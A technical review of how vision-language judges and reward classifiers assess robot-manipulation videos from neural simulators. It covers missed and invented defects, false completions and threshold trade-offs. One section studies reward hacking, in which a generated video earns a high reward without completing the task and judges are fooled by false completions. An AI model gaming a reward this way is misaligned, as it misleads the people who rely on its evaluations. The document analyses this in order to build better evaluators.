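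In *GTASA*, Cudlenco, Masala and Leordeanu (2026) scripted scenes with two to six people in the game *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. They also gave text descriptions of the same scenes to the video generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.2. Volunteers marked a video as invalid if people or objects appeared, disappeared or turned into something else without a plausible explanation.

Three vision-language models then received the same instructions and judged 94 videos that people had unanimously labeled, 45 as valid and 49 as invalid. GPT-5.2-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each right on 56.4% of the videos, Claude Opus 4.6 on 55.3%, and a majority vote of the three on 58.5%. Answering "invalid" every time would have scored 52%, and the margin of error with 94 videos is about ten points, so none of these results is clearly better than guessing.

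These 94 videos should have been the easy cases, since annotators agreed only about 76% of the time on the wider set. People rated 69% of all the game videos valid, but only 18% of Veo's and 13% of Wan's. If the 94 videos followed those rates, a judge could also have scored about 76% just by calling every game video valid and every generated one invalid.

When Cudlenco and colleagues asked the models to describe such videos instead of checking them, they tended to leave out the inconsistencies. The models wrote coherent accounts of scenes in which, for instance, a brown-haired man becomes a blonde woman. This is a risk for any success detector that judges a video from a summary it wrote, because the summary may omit the defect.

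*PhyDetEx* (2025) found a similar tendency in older open models, which mostly labeled generated videos as physically plausible. The paper attributes this to training data with very few impossible events. The newer Qwen3-VL models did better on its test than larger models from the previous generation.

A result from driving also suggests that vision-language judges miss defects. XPeng's *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a neural simulator that generates seven camera views around a car. An old and a new version of the simulator each generated videos of the same 30 scenes. Annotators marked the defects in the videos and converted them into penalty points, and Qwen3-VL-8B did the same with no training for the task. The annotators preferred one version's video in 28 of the scenes, and Qwen3-VL-8B preferred the same version in only 6 of those (21.4%, 95% confidence interval 7.4% to 37.9%).

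That is well below the 50% that coin-flipping would give, but XPeng counts a tie as wrong, so a judge that found no defects in any video would score zero. The low figure is more likely due to many ties than to reversed preferences, because the correlation between the model's penalties and people's was close to zero (0.10), not negative. After training on human annotations, a model built from Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with people in 20 of the 28 scenes, though always choosing the newer simulator would have matched them in 17.

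### Judges that invent defects

*RoboGaze* found the opposite problem. Its 914 clips last from 5 to 149 seconds and come from three robotics generators (Cosmos-Predict2.5, DreamGen and DreamDojo) and two general ones (Wan 2.2 and Veo). Two annotators independently recorded the time, severity and nature of every visible failure in each clip, and a senior annotator merged their labels. The annotators found no failures in 210 clips.

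A judge should return an empty report for a clean clip. The 17% average for standard judges comes from eight models prompted to reason step by step and list the failures. The best model returned an empty report for 23% of the clean clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 19%, which means it reported a failure in about four out of five clean clips.

Some of this may come from asking about many things at once. *RoboGaze* distinguishes 30 types of failure. Suppose a judge checks for each type separately and wrongly reports each one in 5% of clean clips. If those mistakes are independent, it will report at least one failure in 79% of clean clips.

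In the full *RoboGaze* method, each specialized prompt examines the task one step at a time. The critic then rechecks every reported failure against the video and rejects it if normal behaviour explains the frames better, for example if the gripper is hiding an object that an earlier prompt reported as missing. The method averages 85% on clean clips, compared with 93% agreement among senior annotators.

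Tests on one of the models, Gemma4-31B, show how the parts of the method affect its results. With step-by-step prompting, the model returned an empty report for 11% of clean clips. Adding the list of failure types, a severity scale and a description of normal behaviour to a single prompt raised this to 58%, and the full method reached 86%. Removing the critic from the full method lowered the figure to 21%. However, the critic also reduced the share of severe failures found, from 94% to 91%.

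### Discrimination and threshold

The same judge can easily miss real defects and report ones that don't exist. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, describes such a judge with two separate quantities. Discrimination is how well the judge's internal evidence separates defective videos from clean ones. The threshold is how much evidence the judge needs before it reports a defect.

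Suppose a judge's evidence for each video is a single number. The numbers for clean videos follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those for defective videos follow a similar curve with mean 1. The distance between the means, in standard deviations, is called d′ and measures how well the judge can tell defective videos from clean ones. Here are the expected results for 100 defective and 100 clean videos.

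| d′ | Threshold | Defects found | Defects missed | Clean videos flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 31 | 69 | 7 | 62% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 69 | 31 | 31 | 69% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 93 | 7 | 69 | 62% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 93 | 7 | 7 | 93% |

When d′ is 1, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. A high threshold misses most defects, a low one flags most clean videos, and a middle one misses many defects and flags many clean videos. Reducing both kinds of error requires better discrimination, as in the last row.

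If both curves have the same width, the results of a test give an estimate of d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of defective videos that the judge flags, and F is the share of clean videos that it flags. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

In *Non-penetrating World Models*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) drove the camera in six neural simulators into walls and other obstacles. They counted a video as a violation if the camera entered a solid object or jumped past it between frames, or if the object vanished as the camera approached. Three people labelled a random sample, and a majority agreed on 269 videos, 44 of which had violations.

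Claude Opus 5.5 found 91% of the violations (its recall), and 78% of the videos it flagged had one (its precision). GPT-6 Astra had lower recall (81%) but higher precision (92%). The two open models did worse on both measures. Qwen3.8-27B had 59% recall and 70% precision, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 55% recall and 71% precision.

The next table puts both studies on the same scale, with shares and d′ calculated from their published figures. The first four rows cover the *GTASA* videos of people, and the last four cover the videos of obstacles.

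| Judge | Defective videos flagged | Clean videos flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Pro | 98% | 89% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33% | 18% | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27% | 13% | 0.5 |
| Majority of these three | 43% | 24% | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 5% | 3.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81% | 1% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 59% | 5% | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55% | 4% | 1.8 |

The three *GTASA* judges have nearly the same accuracy, but GPT-5.2-Pro flagged 88 of the 94 videos while the other two flagged few. All three discriminate poorly. GPT-5.2-Pro's d′ is slightly higher, but the difference depends on a single missed video and may be due to chance.

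The majority vote helped little because GPT-5.2-Pro nearly always voted "invalid", so the jury flagged a video roughly whenever either of the other two judges did. This lowered the threshold for flagging a video but did not change discrimination.

On the obstacle videos, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are about equally good at telling violations from clean videos. The main difference is that GPT-6 Astra has a higher threshold for reporting a violation. Claude Opus 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B flag clean videos equally often, but Claude detects 40 of the 44 violations and Qwen detects 26. Qwen is therefore worse at telling the two apart, and a stricter or more lenient prompt would not close that gap.

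The much higher d′ on obstacles was measured with newer judges on an easier task, so it doesn't show that newer models have solved the problem in general. Dai and colleagues asked about one kind of event in short clips, and a wall that the camera passes through fills much of the frame. *GTASA*'s game videos have a median length of 49 seconds, and any person or object in them could change at any time.

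Gemini 3.1 Pro's threshold for flagging a video seems to depend on the question. It flagged 18% of the valid *GTASA* videos when asked whether each was valid, but about 81% of the clean *RoboGaze* clips when asked to list failures. The videos also differed, so the wording may not explain the whole gap between these rates.

*RoboGaze*'s critic, a checking step, seems to do more than raise the threshold for flagging a clip. Looking again at a specific claim apparently gives the model better evidence. Without the critic, Gemma4-31B found 94% of severe failures and flagged 79% of clean clips, a d′ of about 0.75. Raising the threshold until it flagged only 14% of clean clips would have cut the failures found to about 37%. With the critic, it flagged 14% of clean clips and found 91% of severe failures. The comparison is rough because one rate counts severe failures and the other counts clips, but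 the gap is large.

### Which defects are hardest to detect

*RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured judges' discrimination separately for five kinds of defect in robot manipulation videos. Two annotators labelled 761 videos from five generators, and the researchers added 130 recorded demonstrations, which they assumed had no defects. For each video, a judge received 16 evenly spaced frames and a question about one kind of defect.

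Each score below is an AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a higher defect score to a randomly chosen defective video than to a randomly chosen clean one. Chance is 0.5, and AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

| Defect | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object vanishes, duplicates or appears | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Object changes shape or appearance | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
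| Object moves before the robot touches it | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Part of the robot bends or stretches | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| One object passes through another | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

All three models do best on objects that vanish or appear and worst on interpenetration. For Gemini 4 Argon, these scores correspond to d′ values of about 2.0 and 1.1, respectively.

A different experiment in *GTASA* suggests one reason. Cudlenco and colleagues took the image-processing parts of six models, including Qwen3-VL, and trained a small network to predict facts about a scene from their output. The network detected whether a particular person or object was visible with a balanced accuracy of 83% to 86%, but its accuracy was only 51% to 54%, barely above chance, at identifying which of two people was closer to the camera. A vanished cup changes which objects are visible, but a finger inside a cup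 can look almost the same as one in front of it to a model that can't judge depth.

Some of the difficulty comes from the choice of frames. Yang, Ni and colleagues reconstructed the scene in 3D, picked out the frames in which one object might be entering another, and gave those to Gemini 4 Argon with the same basic question. Its AUROC on interpenetration rose from 0.78 to 0.89. On an outside benchmark of only 70 videos, it rose less, from 0.74 to 0.79.

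The same study has evidence that judges raise more false alarms on generated video than on recorded video. With a single threshold for all videos, Gemini 4 Argon flagged interpenetration in 3.8% of the recorded demonstrations and in about 47 of the 132 videos from one generator, Cosmos 2.5. Annotators found it in only 15 of those 132. Even if Gemini was right about all 15, it flagged at least 32 of the other 117, or 27%. Annotators may have missed some brief contacts, but they would have had to miss a great many to explain the difference. A false-alarm rate measured on camera footage can therefore be far too low for video from a neural simulator.

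None of these tests measures how well a judge detects disagreement between camera views. *RoboGaze* uses only single-view clips and leaves the comparison of views to future work. XPeng's evaluator looks for defects in each camera's video separately, so it could miss a contradiction between two views that are each plausible.

XPeng measures this kind of disagreement with geometry instead. If two cameras show the same car, the lines of sight from the cameras to the car's centre should pass close to each other. The average gap between the lines was 18 centimetres in the older version of the simulator and 17 in the final version of the new one. Some gap is normal because each camera sees a different part of the car, and the centre of the visible part differs between views. XPeng compares only versions of its own simulator, not recorded footage, so it's hard to tell how much of the 17 centimetres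 is error. Applying this test to robot video would require calibrated cameras and a way to handle a wrist camera that sees only part of each object.

### Whether noticing a defect changes the verdict

A defect can leave the outcome of a task unchanged, prevent success, or produce it. When the task is to put a cup on a shelf, a sticker that duplicates on a far wall does not matter, but a cup that vanishes on the way makes the task fail. A block that passes through the side of a closed box can complete the task of putting it inside. The studies of defects described so far do not show what a judge would have decided in these cases.

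*WFM-Eval* (Khose, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of several vision-language models with human labels of task completion on 468 clips of robot manipulation. The best model, Kimi-K2.5, agreed with the human labels on 74.4% of clips, within the 66% to 79% range that Tseng and colleagues found for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-14B accepted too many failures, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected too many successes. Combining judges did not cancel these biases.

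Khose and colleagues used a separate model to locate objects in each frame and compared the results with a recording of the same task. They counted as defects any objects that appeared, vanished, drifted or jumped without a matching event in the recording. They report these counts separately from the judges' results, so the study does not show whether the judges made more mistakes on clips with vanishing objects. If they did, it would also matter whether those mistakes were mostly false positives or false negatives.

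Two other studies tested both abilities on the same videos. In *RoboJudge*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026) had people rate 800 generated clips from 1 to 5 on physical plausibility and, separately, on whether the video followed and completed the instruction. The two ratings can differ widely. A clip in which a hand completes an insertion despite changes in the objects scored 3 for plausibility and 5 for the instruction. Another, in which a robot moves believably but does not finish packing, scored 4 for plausibility and 2 for the instruction.

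| Judge | Correlation with people, plausibility | Correlation with people, instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.59 | 0.54 |

Most of the models are better at judging the instruction, though Gemini 3.5 Flash is an exception. GPT-5.5 has the largest gap of these four, and in one example it overlooks duplicated stickers and extra hands. *PhysicsLENS* (2026) found a similar pattern on 439 generated videos, with individual judges averaging an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.71 for task completion but only 0.58 for detecting physical violations.

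*PhysicsLENS* then combined the judges' scores with other measurements of the video, including one that tracks vanishing objects. The average for detecting violations rose from 0.58 to 0.72, while the average for task completion rose from 0.71 to 0.76. The smaller gain for task completion makes sense if many defects do not affect the outcome.

How much a defect should count also depends on the evaluator's instructions. *WorldFailBench* (2026) instructs its judge to ignore artifacts in generated video unless they prevent it from assessing the outcome, and allows the answer "unjudgeable". Changes after the judge has seen the task completed do not matter, so a can that lands in the bin and then disappears counts as a success. Under Tseng and colleagues' prompt for lifting a cube, by contrast, a video fails if the cube is not always visible.

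*Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its judge must classify how the object reached its final position, with "teleported" among the options, before giving a verdict on success. This order is meant to stop the judge from seeing a good last frame and inventing a process to fit it. The right final position is only one of three conditions for success. A block that jumps to its target would probably pass under *WorldFailBench*'s prompt and fail under this one.

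The stricter approach works only if the judge can recognize the defect. A rule that failed every video in which Gemini 4 Argon reports interpenetration would reject at least a quarter of the Cosmos 2.5 videos in which people saw none, whether or not they showed a completed task. A policy could then lose a large part of its score to nonexistent defects. Under the lenient approach, a judge that misses defects does little harm when they are irrelevant, but it also accepts successes that only a defect made possible.

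Ma and colleagues' clips could show directly whether defects affect a judge's verdicts, because people rated both instruction following and plausibility. Researchers could take the clips that people gave 5 for instruction following and compare the judge's instruction scores for the plausible and implausible ones. Lower scores on the implausible clips would mean that defects make the judge reject real successes. The same comparison among clips that people rated low for instruction following would show whether defects make the judge accept more failures. In each comparison, the plausible and implausible clips would need to contain similar tasks, because difficult contact produces both more defects and more failures.

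## Generated frames that only look like a finished task

The most harmful defect is a false completion, in which the generated video ends with the task done although the same actions would have failed in reality. *ProWorld* (2026) calls this an interaction hallucination and gives the example of a missed grasp that the simulator renders as a successful lift.

### How a near miss becomes a success

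Suppose a robot has to put a mug on a shelf.

1. The policy closes the gripper a centimetre to the left of the mug. On a real robot, the mug would stay on the table.
2. The simulator predicts the next frames from the picture and the command. In nearly all its training videos, a gripper that closes this near a mug then lifts it, so the simulator draws the mug rising.
3. The new frames join the history. They show a held mug, so later frames continue from there, and the policy carries the mug instead of trying the grasp again.
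4. The last frame shows the mug on the shelf. A judge that compares this frame with the goal accepts the rollout.

The judge has read the last frame correctly, so a model with sharper eyesight would accept it too.

The command differed from that of a good grasp, which gave the simulator some evidence of the miss. Whether that evidence is enough to make the simulator draw a miss depends on how common failures are in the training data and how much weight the network gives to the command. Suppose the off-centre command is ten times as common before failed grasps as before successful ones. The table gives the probability that the simulator draws a lift if it uses this full ratio, and if it treats the command as only twice as common before failures.

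| Failed grasps among similar moments in training | Command fully used | Command underused |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 83% | 96% |
| 15% | 36% | 74% |
| 50% | 9% | 33% |

The numbers are invented, and no network computes probabilities this neatly. But two possible remedies are training on more failures and building a network that gives the command more weight.

Several simulators make tasks look easier than they are. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) ran policies on three tasks in two neural simulators, and both showed more progress than the policies made on the real robot. The comparison used only five real and eleven generated rollouts for each policy and task. In *DreamTrue*, weak policies scored too high in Ctrl-World because it showed tasks being completed after failed grasps. WorldGym's overestimates for OpenVLA with noisy actions fit the same explanation. Strong policies can still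 score too low because drift in the generated video spoils some of their successes.

### Testing simulators on failed actions

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* that few systematic tests of action following go beyond expert demonstrations. These demonstrations contain few near misses, so a simulator can do well on them and still show failed attempts as successes.

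Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dWorldEval*, tested failed actions directly. They blame false completions partly on training data full of successes, but mostly on network design. Most simulators start from a video model that has learned from huge amounts of footage how scenes usually continue. Developers then add the robot's commands as a side input, but the learned visual patterns often override them. The dWorldEval simulator instead turns images, words and actions into tokens in a single sequence, so the actions can directly influence every part of the image.

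The test used two sets of rollouts from LIBERO: successes by a fully trained policy and failures by undertrained versions. Each simulator received the recorded actions, and the researchers compared its video with LIBERO's. A common measure for this is LPIPS, which compares the features that a trained network extracts from two images (0 means identical). But most of a frame is an unchanging table, so a simulator can score well while getting the movement wrong. Li, Zhou and colleagues therefore also compared the changes between frames:

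ΔLPIPS = average over t of d(ôₜ₊ₖ − ôₜ, oₜ₊ₖ − oₜ)

Here o is a true frame, ô is a generated one, k is a fixed number of steps, and d is the LPIPS distance after rescaling both difference images to the same strength.

| Simulator | LPIPS | ΔLPIPS, successful actions | ΔLPIPS, failed actions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldEval | 0.262 | 0.423 | 0.701 | 66% |
| WorldGym | 0.218 | 0.347 | 0.650 | 87% |
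| Ctrl-World | 0.220 | 0.334 | 0.416 | 25% |
| dWorldEval | 0.215 | 0.315 | 0.352 | 12% |

WorldGym and dWorldEval score nearly the same on ordinary LPIPS, but on failed actions WorldGym's movement error, measured by ΔLPIPS, is almost twice as large. When Li, Zhou and colleagues gave dWorldEval actions from other episodes, its ΔLPIPS rose from 0.324 to 0.697. WorldGym and WorldEval have about that much error on failures even when they are given the right actions.

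In one example where the policy misses a grasp, WorldGym shows a successful pickup, WorldEval adds objects that don't exist, Ctrl-World's video doesn't follow the actions, and dWorldEval reproduces the miss. Only WorldGym's video is a false completion, but all three errors raise ΔLPIPS. The paper doesn't count how many failed rollouts each simulator turned into successes, so the table shows that simulators follow failed actions poorly but not how often a judge mistakes the resulting video for a success.

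The results only partly support the idea that network design is the main problem. Li, Zhou and colleagues report training all four simulators on the same data, which for LIBERO included about 1,000 failed rollouts and 5,500 demonstrations. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model*, the conference version of the paper, therefore argues that adding failures is not enough. But Ctrl-World also takes actions as a side input, and its error rises by only a quarter. dWorldEval also differs from the others in its pretraining and memory, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of how actions enter the network.

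*VLAW* has more direct evidence about training data. It fine-tuned Ctrl-World for five kinds of task, including stacking blocks and scooping peanuts, and replayed recorded actions in the model. It then labelled the outcomes in 50 generated clips of physical interaction and compared them with what had happened on the robot.

| Ctrl-World fine-tuned on | Failures drawn as successes | Successes drawn as failures |
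|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 11 of 20 | 2 of 30 |
| Demonstrations and the policy's own attempts | 1 of 20 | 4 of 30 |

When trained on demonstrations alone, the simulator showed more than half of the failures as successes (95% confidence interval about 34% to 74%). After the researchers added the policy's own successes and failures to the training data, the same network design did so for one failure in 20 (about 1% to 24%). Some of the improvement may come from more data of any kind, since image quality improved too, but the number of successes it showed correctly did not go up.

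The two studies disagree less than they seem to. *VLAW* tested its simulator on the same kinds of failure the simulator had just been trained on. Li, Zhou and colleagues object that no dataset can cover every wrong action, and an evaluator usually wants to test a policy whose mistakes are new. Failure data seems a good remedy for a team that keeps working on the same tasks with similar policies, but a less certain one for a general test of unfamiliar policies.

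### Ghost contact, coasting and jumps

Some false completions leave visible traces. The judge's prompt in *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* describes three of them.

In ghost contact, an object moves when the gripper comes near it without touching it, or touches it only for a moment. For example, a toaster door might swing shut before the gripper reaches it.

An object can also keep moving after the robot stops pushing it. For example, the gripper may push a door halfway and pull back, yet the door keeps closing. Every frame may look normal, so the judge has to compare when the gripper stopped pushing with when the door stopped moving.

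In a frame jump, the object is on the table in one frame and at its goal in the next. A judge that receives only frames 0, 20 and 40 can't distinguish a jump from a quick, competent move. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge in *Masked Visual Actions*, receives all 81 frames of each clip, so its input includes the frames immediately before and after any jump.

The software makes Gemini output whether the robot caused the outcome, then the mechanism (such as "robot_grasped", "teleported" or "autonomous"), then its reasoning, and only then whether the task succeeded. A language model generates each word based on what it has already written, so a model that has just chosen "teleported" should be less likely to report success.

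A video counts as a success only if the final state matches the goal, the robot caused that state, and the gripper was touching and moving the object as it reached the goal.

*Masked Visual Actions* does not compare this order with the reverse, so how much the order helps is unknown. It does show that the whole pipeline carries some information about real outcomes. When Gemini chose the best of several simulated attempts for a robot to execute, the robot's success rate rose with the number of attempts Gemini could choose from, up to ten. A decent judge with an ordinary prompt would probably produce a similar improvement.

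In *WorldLine* (2026), another team tested the same simulator with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge. The judge predicted success with 72% accuracy on videos from *Masked Visual Actions* and with 71% to 74% accuracy on videos from the other four simulators. These figures combine the judge's errors in reading the videos with the simulators' own errors, and they don't separate false positives from missed successes.

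Counting progress without contact as failure does not remove the inflation either. *Masked Visual Actions* used this rule when evaluating policies, but success rates were still consistently higher in the generated video than in RoboCasa. The main text says people graded these rollouts by hand, while the appendix describes a fully automatic process. If people did the grading, most of the excess probably came from false completions with a convincing grasp. The simulator's training data included failed attempts, so some failure data was not enough to prevent the inflation.

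### Requiring a more confident yes

*VLAW* applies a cut-off of 0.8 to its judge's probability of "yes", which is stricter than accepting the judge's direct answer. The judge is Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model that the researchers fine-tuned on the outcomes of real rollouts. It receives 16 frames per trajectory. The table compares the direct answers and the cut-off results with human labels on 40 trajectories.

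| | Direct yes or no | Probability of "yes" above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 15 | 10 |
| Successes rejected | 7 | 12 |
| Failures accepted (false positives) | 8 | 2 |
| Failures rejected | 10 | 16 |

The cut-off removed six of the eight false positives, reducing the false-positive rate from 44% to 11%. It also rejected five of the 15 successes that the judge had correctly accepted, so recall fell from 68% to 45%. Balanced accuracy hardly changed (from 0.62 to 0.67). With only 18 failures, the 95% intervals for the two false-positive rates are wide (about 25% to 66% and 3% to 33%).

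This trade is sensible for *VLAW*, which generates 500 trajectories per task and trains the policy on those the judge accepts. Rejecting a real success does little harm because the researchers can generate another, while a false positive trains the policy on a failed movement. The share of accepted trajectories that really show success rises from 65% to 83%.

The stricter cut-off would be a poor choice for measuring a success rate. It gives 30%, whereas people labelled 22 of the 40 trajectories (55%) as successes. The direct answers give 57.5%, because their false positives and missed successes nearly cancel.

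*VLAW* does not specify whether these 40 trajectories were generated or recorded. They were probably generated, because the researchers use the judge to filter generated rollouts and discuss the cut-off in that context. They also already had a success label for every real rollout, so they would have had little reason to label those again by hand. Since this is only an inference, the result shouldn't be cited as a measured false-positive rate on generated video. If the trajectories were generated, the labels record what the videos showed. The eight false positives would then all be cases where the judge misread the video, and any false completion that also fooled the labeller would count as a true success.

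### High scores for videos without the task

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, study false success in a different setting, where the reward trains the video model itself. They began with two general reward models for generated video, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex, but the rewards mostly fluctuated within a narrow range and the videos hardly improved. They then picked out four generated videos as examples of reward hacking, in which the model earns reward without doing what its designers wanted.

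| Instruction | Fault in the video | Score they highlight | Score for following the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move two cans apart | blur, shadow or an obstruction hides defects | visual quality, 0.79 of 1 | 0.35 of 1 |
| Grasp a sofa cushion | little or no movement | following the instruction, 2.76 of 5 | 2.76 of 5 |
| Move a green object to a tray | simplified background | visual quality, 0.80 of 1 | 0.76 of 1 |
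| Open a tissue box | breaks physical laws | physics, 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

These examples are weaker than they first seem. Two of the high scores are for visual quality, which a clear video of an idle robot could also earn. The tissue-box video got the lowest possible score for following the instruction, so the reward model did detect a problem. Only the green-object video scored well for following the instruction, and its listed fault is a simplified background rather than an unfinished task.

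A real problem arises when a team adds such scores together. Li, Lin and colleagues' own judge, an agent that inspects a video in several steps, combines three ratings:

R = (0.70T + 0.20P + 0.10V) × (0.5 + 0.5P)

T is task completion, P physical plausibility and V visual quality, each at most 1. In one demonstration, the robot is supposed to grasp and place a green cube, but the agent finds no grasp or placement in the video. With T = 0, P = 1 and V = 0.8, the formula still gives a reward of 0.28. A final rule, the failure gate, therefore sets the reward to zero when the evidence shows that the robot failed or when the video doesn't show enough to justify credit.

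The researchers tested this on 60 clips that showed a failure or hid the outcome. When scoring directly, Doubao 2.1 Pro gave a positive reward to 50 of them and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to 57. The agent without its gate did little better, at 48 and 51. With the gate, the counts fell to 0 and 3. Any reward above zero counts as an error, so much of this drop probably comes from removing small rewards for plausible pictures rather than from recognizing failure better. The gate didn't increase rejections among 20 clips that showed progress.

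In a related step, the agent describes the frames before it sees the instruction, so that it can't mistake what the robot was supposed to do for what it did. Removing this step from the full agent raised erroneous rewards from 0 to 6 with Doubao and from 3 to 6 with Qwen. Separating observation from judgment seems to help a little, although the counts are small.

These results do not give a false-positive rate for generated video. The failure clips that the paper illustrates are edited footage. One repeats its first frame throughout, and another shrinks most frames to 6 by 4 pixels and enlarges them again. The reference labels were assigned automatically. The researchers also developed 16 versions of the agent on the same clips, so it is likely to make errors more often on new videos.

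### A perfect last frame after an impossible path

A robot might have to put a red block in a box. In the generated video, the gripper closes on empty air beside the block. In the next frame, the block is in the box with the gripper open above it, and the video's last frame has no visible flaws. The published criteria would differ widely in how they treat this video.

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
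| *VLAW*: outcome in the final state | success |
| dWorldEval: progress score for the last frame | probably success |
| *Masked Visual Actions*: goal reached, and caused by the robot | failure |
| Li, Lin and colleagues: formula and gate | 0.53 if the task counts as complete with major physical defects, 0 if it counts as failed |

dWorldEval has no separate judge. The network predicts a progress score along with each frame, and a final score of 1 means success. It learned these scores from a vision-language model that rated frames one at a time, with instructions not to infer anything from earlier frames. Li, Zhou and colleagues report that the scores closely match human judgment, but the people graded only the final generated frame. Neither they nor the network had to notice how the block got there. The design therefore depends on the simulator not producing such jumps in the first place.

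It is reasonable to judge success only by the end state. Someone who wants a tidy table cares that the block is in the box, not how it got there. The rule is easy to apply, leaves little to argue about, and doesn't penalize a policy for an unusual method, such as nudging the block in with its wrist. Checkers in conventional simulators mostly work this way too, so a team that wants to reproduce LIBERO's success rates should use its criterion.

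However, judging success by the end state relies on physics to constrain how the scene got there. On a real table or in a physics engine, a block can't get into the box unless something moves it, and usually only the robot is moving, so the final state is good evidence of what the robot did. A neural simulator doesn't enforce this constraint, so the block may be in the box because the policy put it there or because boxes in the training videos usually end up with blocks in them. The rollout is meant to test the policy, so a success that the policy didn't cause shouldn't count.

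That is a strong argument for requiring the robot to cause the object's motion, but the requirement is hard to write down. Under the third condition in *Masked Visual Actions*, the object must reach its goal while the gripper is moving it. A robot that drops a can into a basket would fail, because the can lands after the release. So would one that pushes a drawer and lets it roll shut. The prompt to Gemini specifies that the simulated environment has no momentum, which may suit closing a toaster door but not dropping, pouring or throwing. A better rule would require the object's motion to follow from what the robot did to it, allowing for gravity and momentum.

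This rule will also reject some secure grasps, because judges are poor at detecting contact and the gripper often hides where it touches the object.

It also matters where the jump happens. If the gripper has closed on empty air, the real robot would almost certainly have failed. If it has a firm grip on the block and is already above the box when the block jumps the last few centimetres, the real robot would probably have succeeded. The strict rule fails both videos and the end-state rule passes both, so each is probably wrong about one of them. When the frames before the jump don't show whether the real robot would have succeeded, "undecidable" is a more accurate label than pass or fail, and generating the rollout again from the same actions may show whether the success was a fluke.

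The most useful practice is probably to record, for each rollout, whether the goal state was reached and whether the robot visibly caused it. A rollout that reaches the goal state without the robot visibly causing it is a suspected false completion. Evaluators should report the share of these rollouts separately for each policy, since it will probably be higher for weak policies.

Even then, both answers can be yes for a false completion. When WorldGym turned the missed grasp into a pickup, a judge could well have seen a gripper holding and moving an object. The evidence of the miss was in the commands, which a judge given only the video and the task description cannot see.

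## Trained reward classifiers compared with general vision-language judges

Training a policy in a neural simulator requires thousands of success judgments, so some teams use a small reward classifier, which runs much faster than a general vision-language model. The classifier learns from labelled attempts on a robot or in a conventional simulator, so its training data doesn't include generated frames. A vision-language judge learns from a much wider range of images, which might make it more reliable on unfamiliar video.

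### How WMPO builds a classifier

In *WMPO*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) train policies entirely inside a neural simulator. They first run the starting policy 128 or 1,280 times, in a conventional simulator called MimicGen or on a physical robot. They then train both the neural simulator and the classifier on these attempts.

The classifier takes eight-frame clips as input. Its main part is VideoMAE, a network trained to fill in hidden patches of video. One further layer turns VideoMAE's output into a probability of success.

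1. The last eight frames of each successful attempt serve as a positive example.
2. Negative examples are earlier clips from successful attempts and any clips from failed ones. The researchers leave out clips that partly overlap the end of a success.
3. Each training batch has a balanced number of positives and negatives.
4. To judge a generated rollout, the classifier scores every eight-frame window, moving forward one frame at a time. The rollout counts as a success if any window scores above a threshold, which the researchers choose on validation data.

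Zhu and colleagues report an F1 score above 0.95 on every task but don't specify whether the test videos were generated. They probably tested on MimicGen's own video, where the outcomes were already known, so the score shouldn't be cited as accuracy on generated frames. It is a good score for familiar video. On their assembly task, where the starting policy succeeds 19.5% of the time, an F1 of 0.95 means the classifier labels at most about 2.5% of failures as successes.

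Even a good classifier can only judge success accurately if the simulator generates the right outcome. In one example, a real robot gets a square nut stuck on a rod. The generated video matches the real one until the final frame, where it doesn't show the nut stuck. Such cases are reportedly relatively rare.

### How the any-window rule multiplies errors

A failed rollout passes if the classifier misreads just one window. If it wrongly passes each window with probability p, and the errors in n windows are independent, the chance that the rollout passes is

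P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% error rate and 30 windows, 26% of failures pass.

The true figure for 30 overlapping windows is lower because neighbouring windows in WMPO share seven of their eight frames, so when one is misread, its neighbours usually are too. If errors come in runs of eight windows, a 1% error rate per window produces only an eighth as many separate mistakes, and about 4% of failures are judged successes.

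But moving one frame at a time also creates many more windows, 233 in a 240-frame rollout. If errors were independent, 90% of failures would pass, and if errors came in runs of eight, about 25% would. Even windows far apart show the same scene, so their errors probably cluster too, which would lower the figure further.

On generated video, the rule makes brief defects more likely to cause a false success. If an object appears in its goal position for a quarter of a second, a judge that receives three frames will probably miss it, while a classifier that scores every window will score the frames that show it and may accept the rollout. Failed attempts also tend to run until the time limit, which gives the classifier more chances to accept them.

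Stopping at the first success makes sense because later drift then can't spoil a completed task. *WoVR+* (October 2026) still ignores all frames after the first detected success. It also splits long tasks into stages and starts short rollouts from each one, which leaves fewer frames in which a false success could appear. Another safeguard would be to require the finished state to last for two non-overlapping windows.

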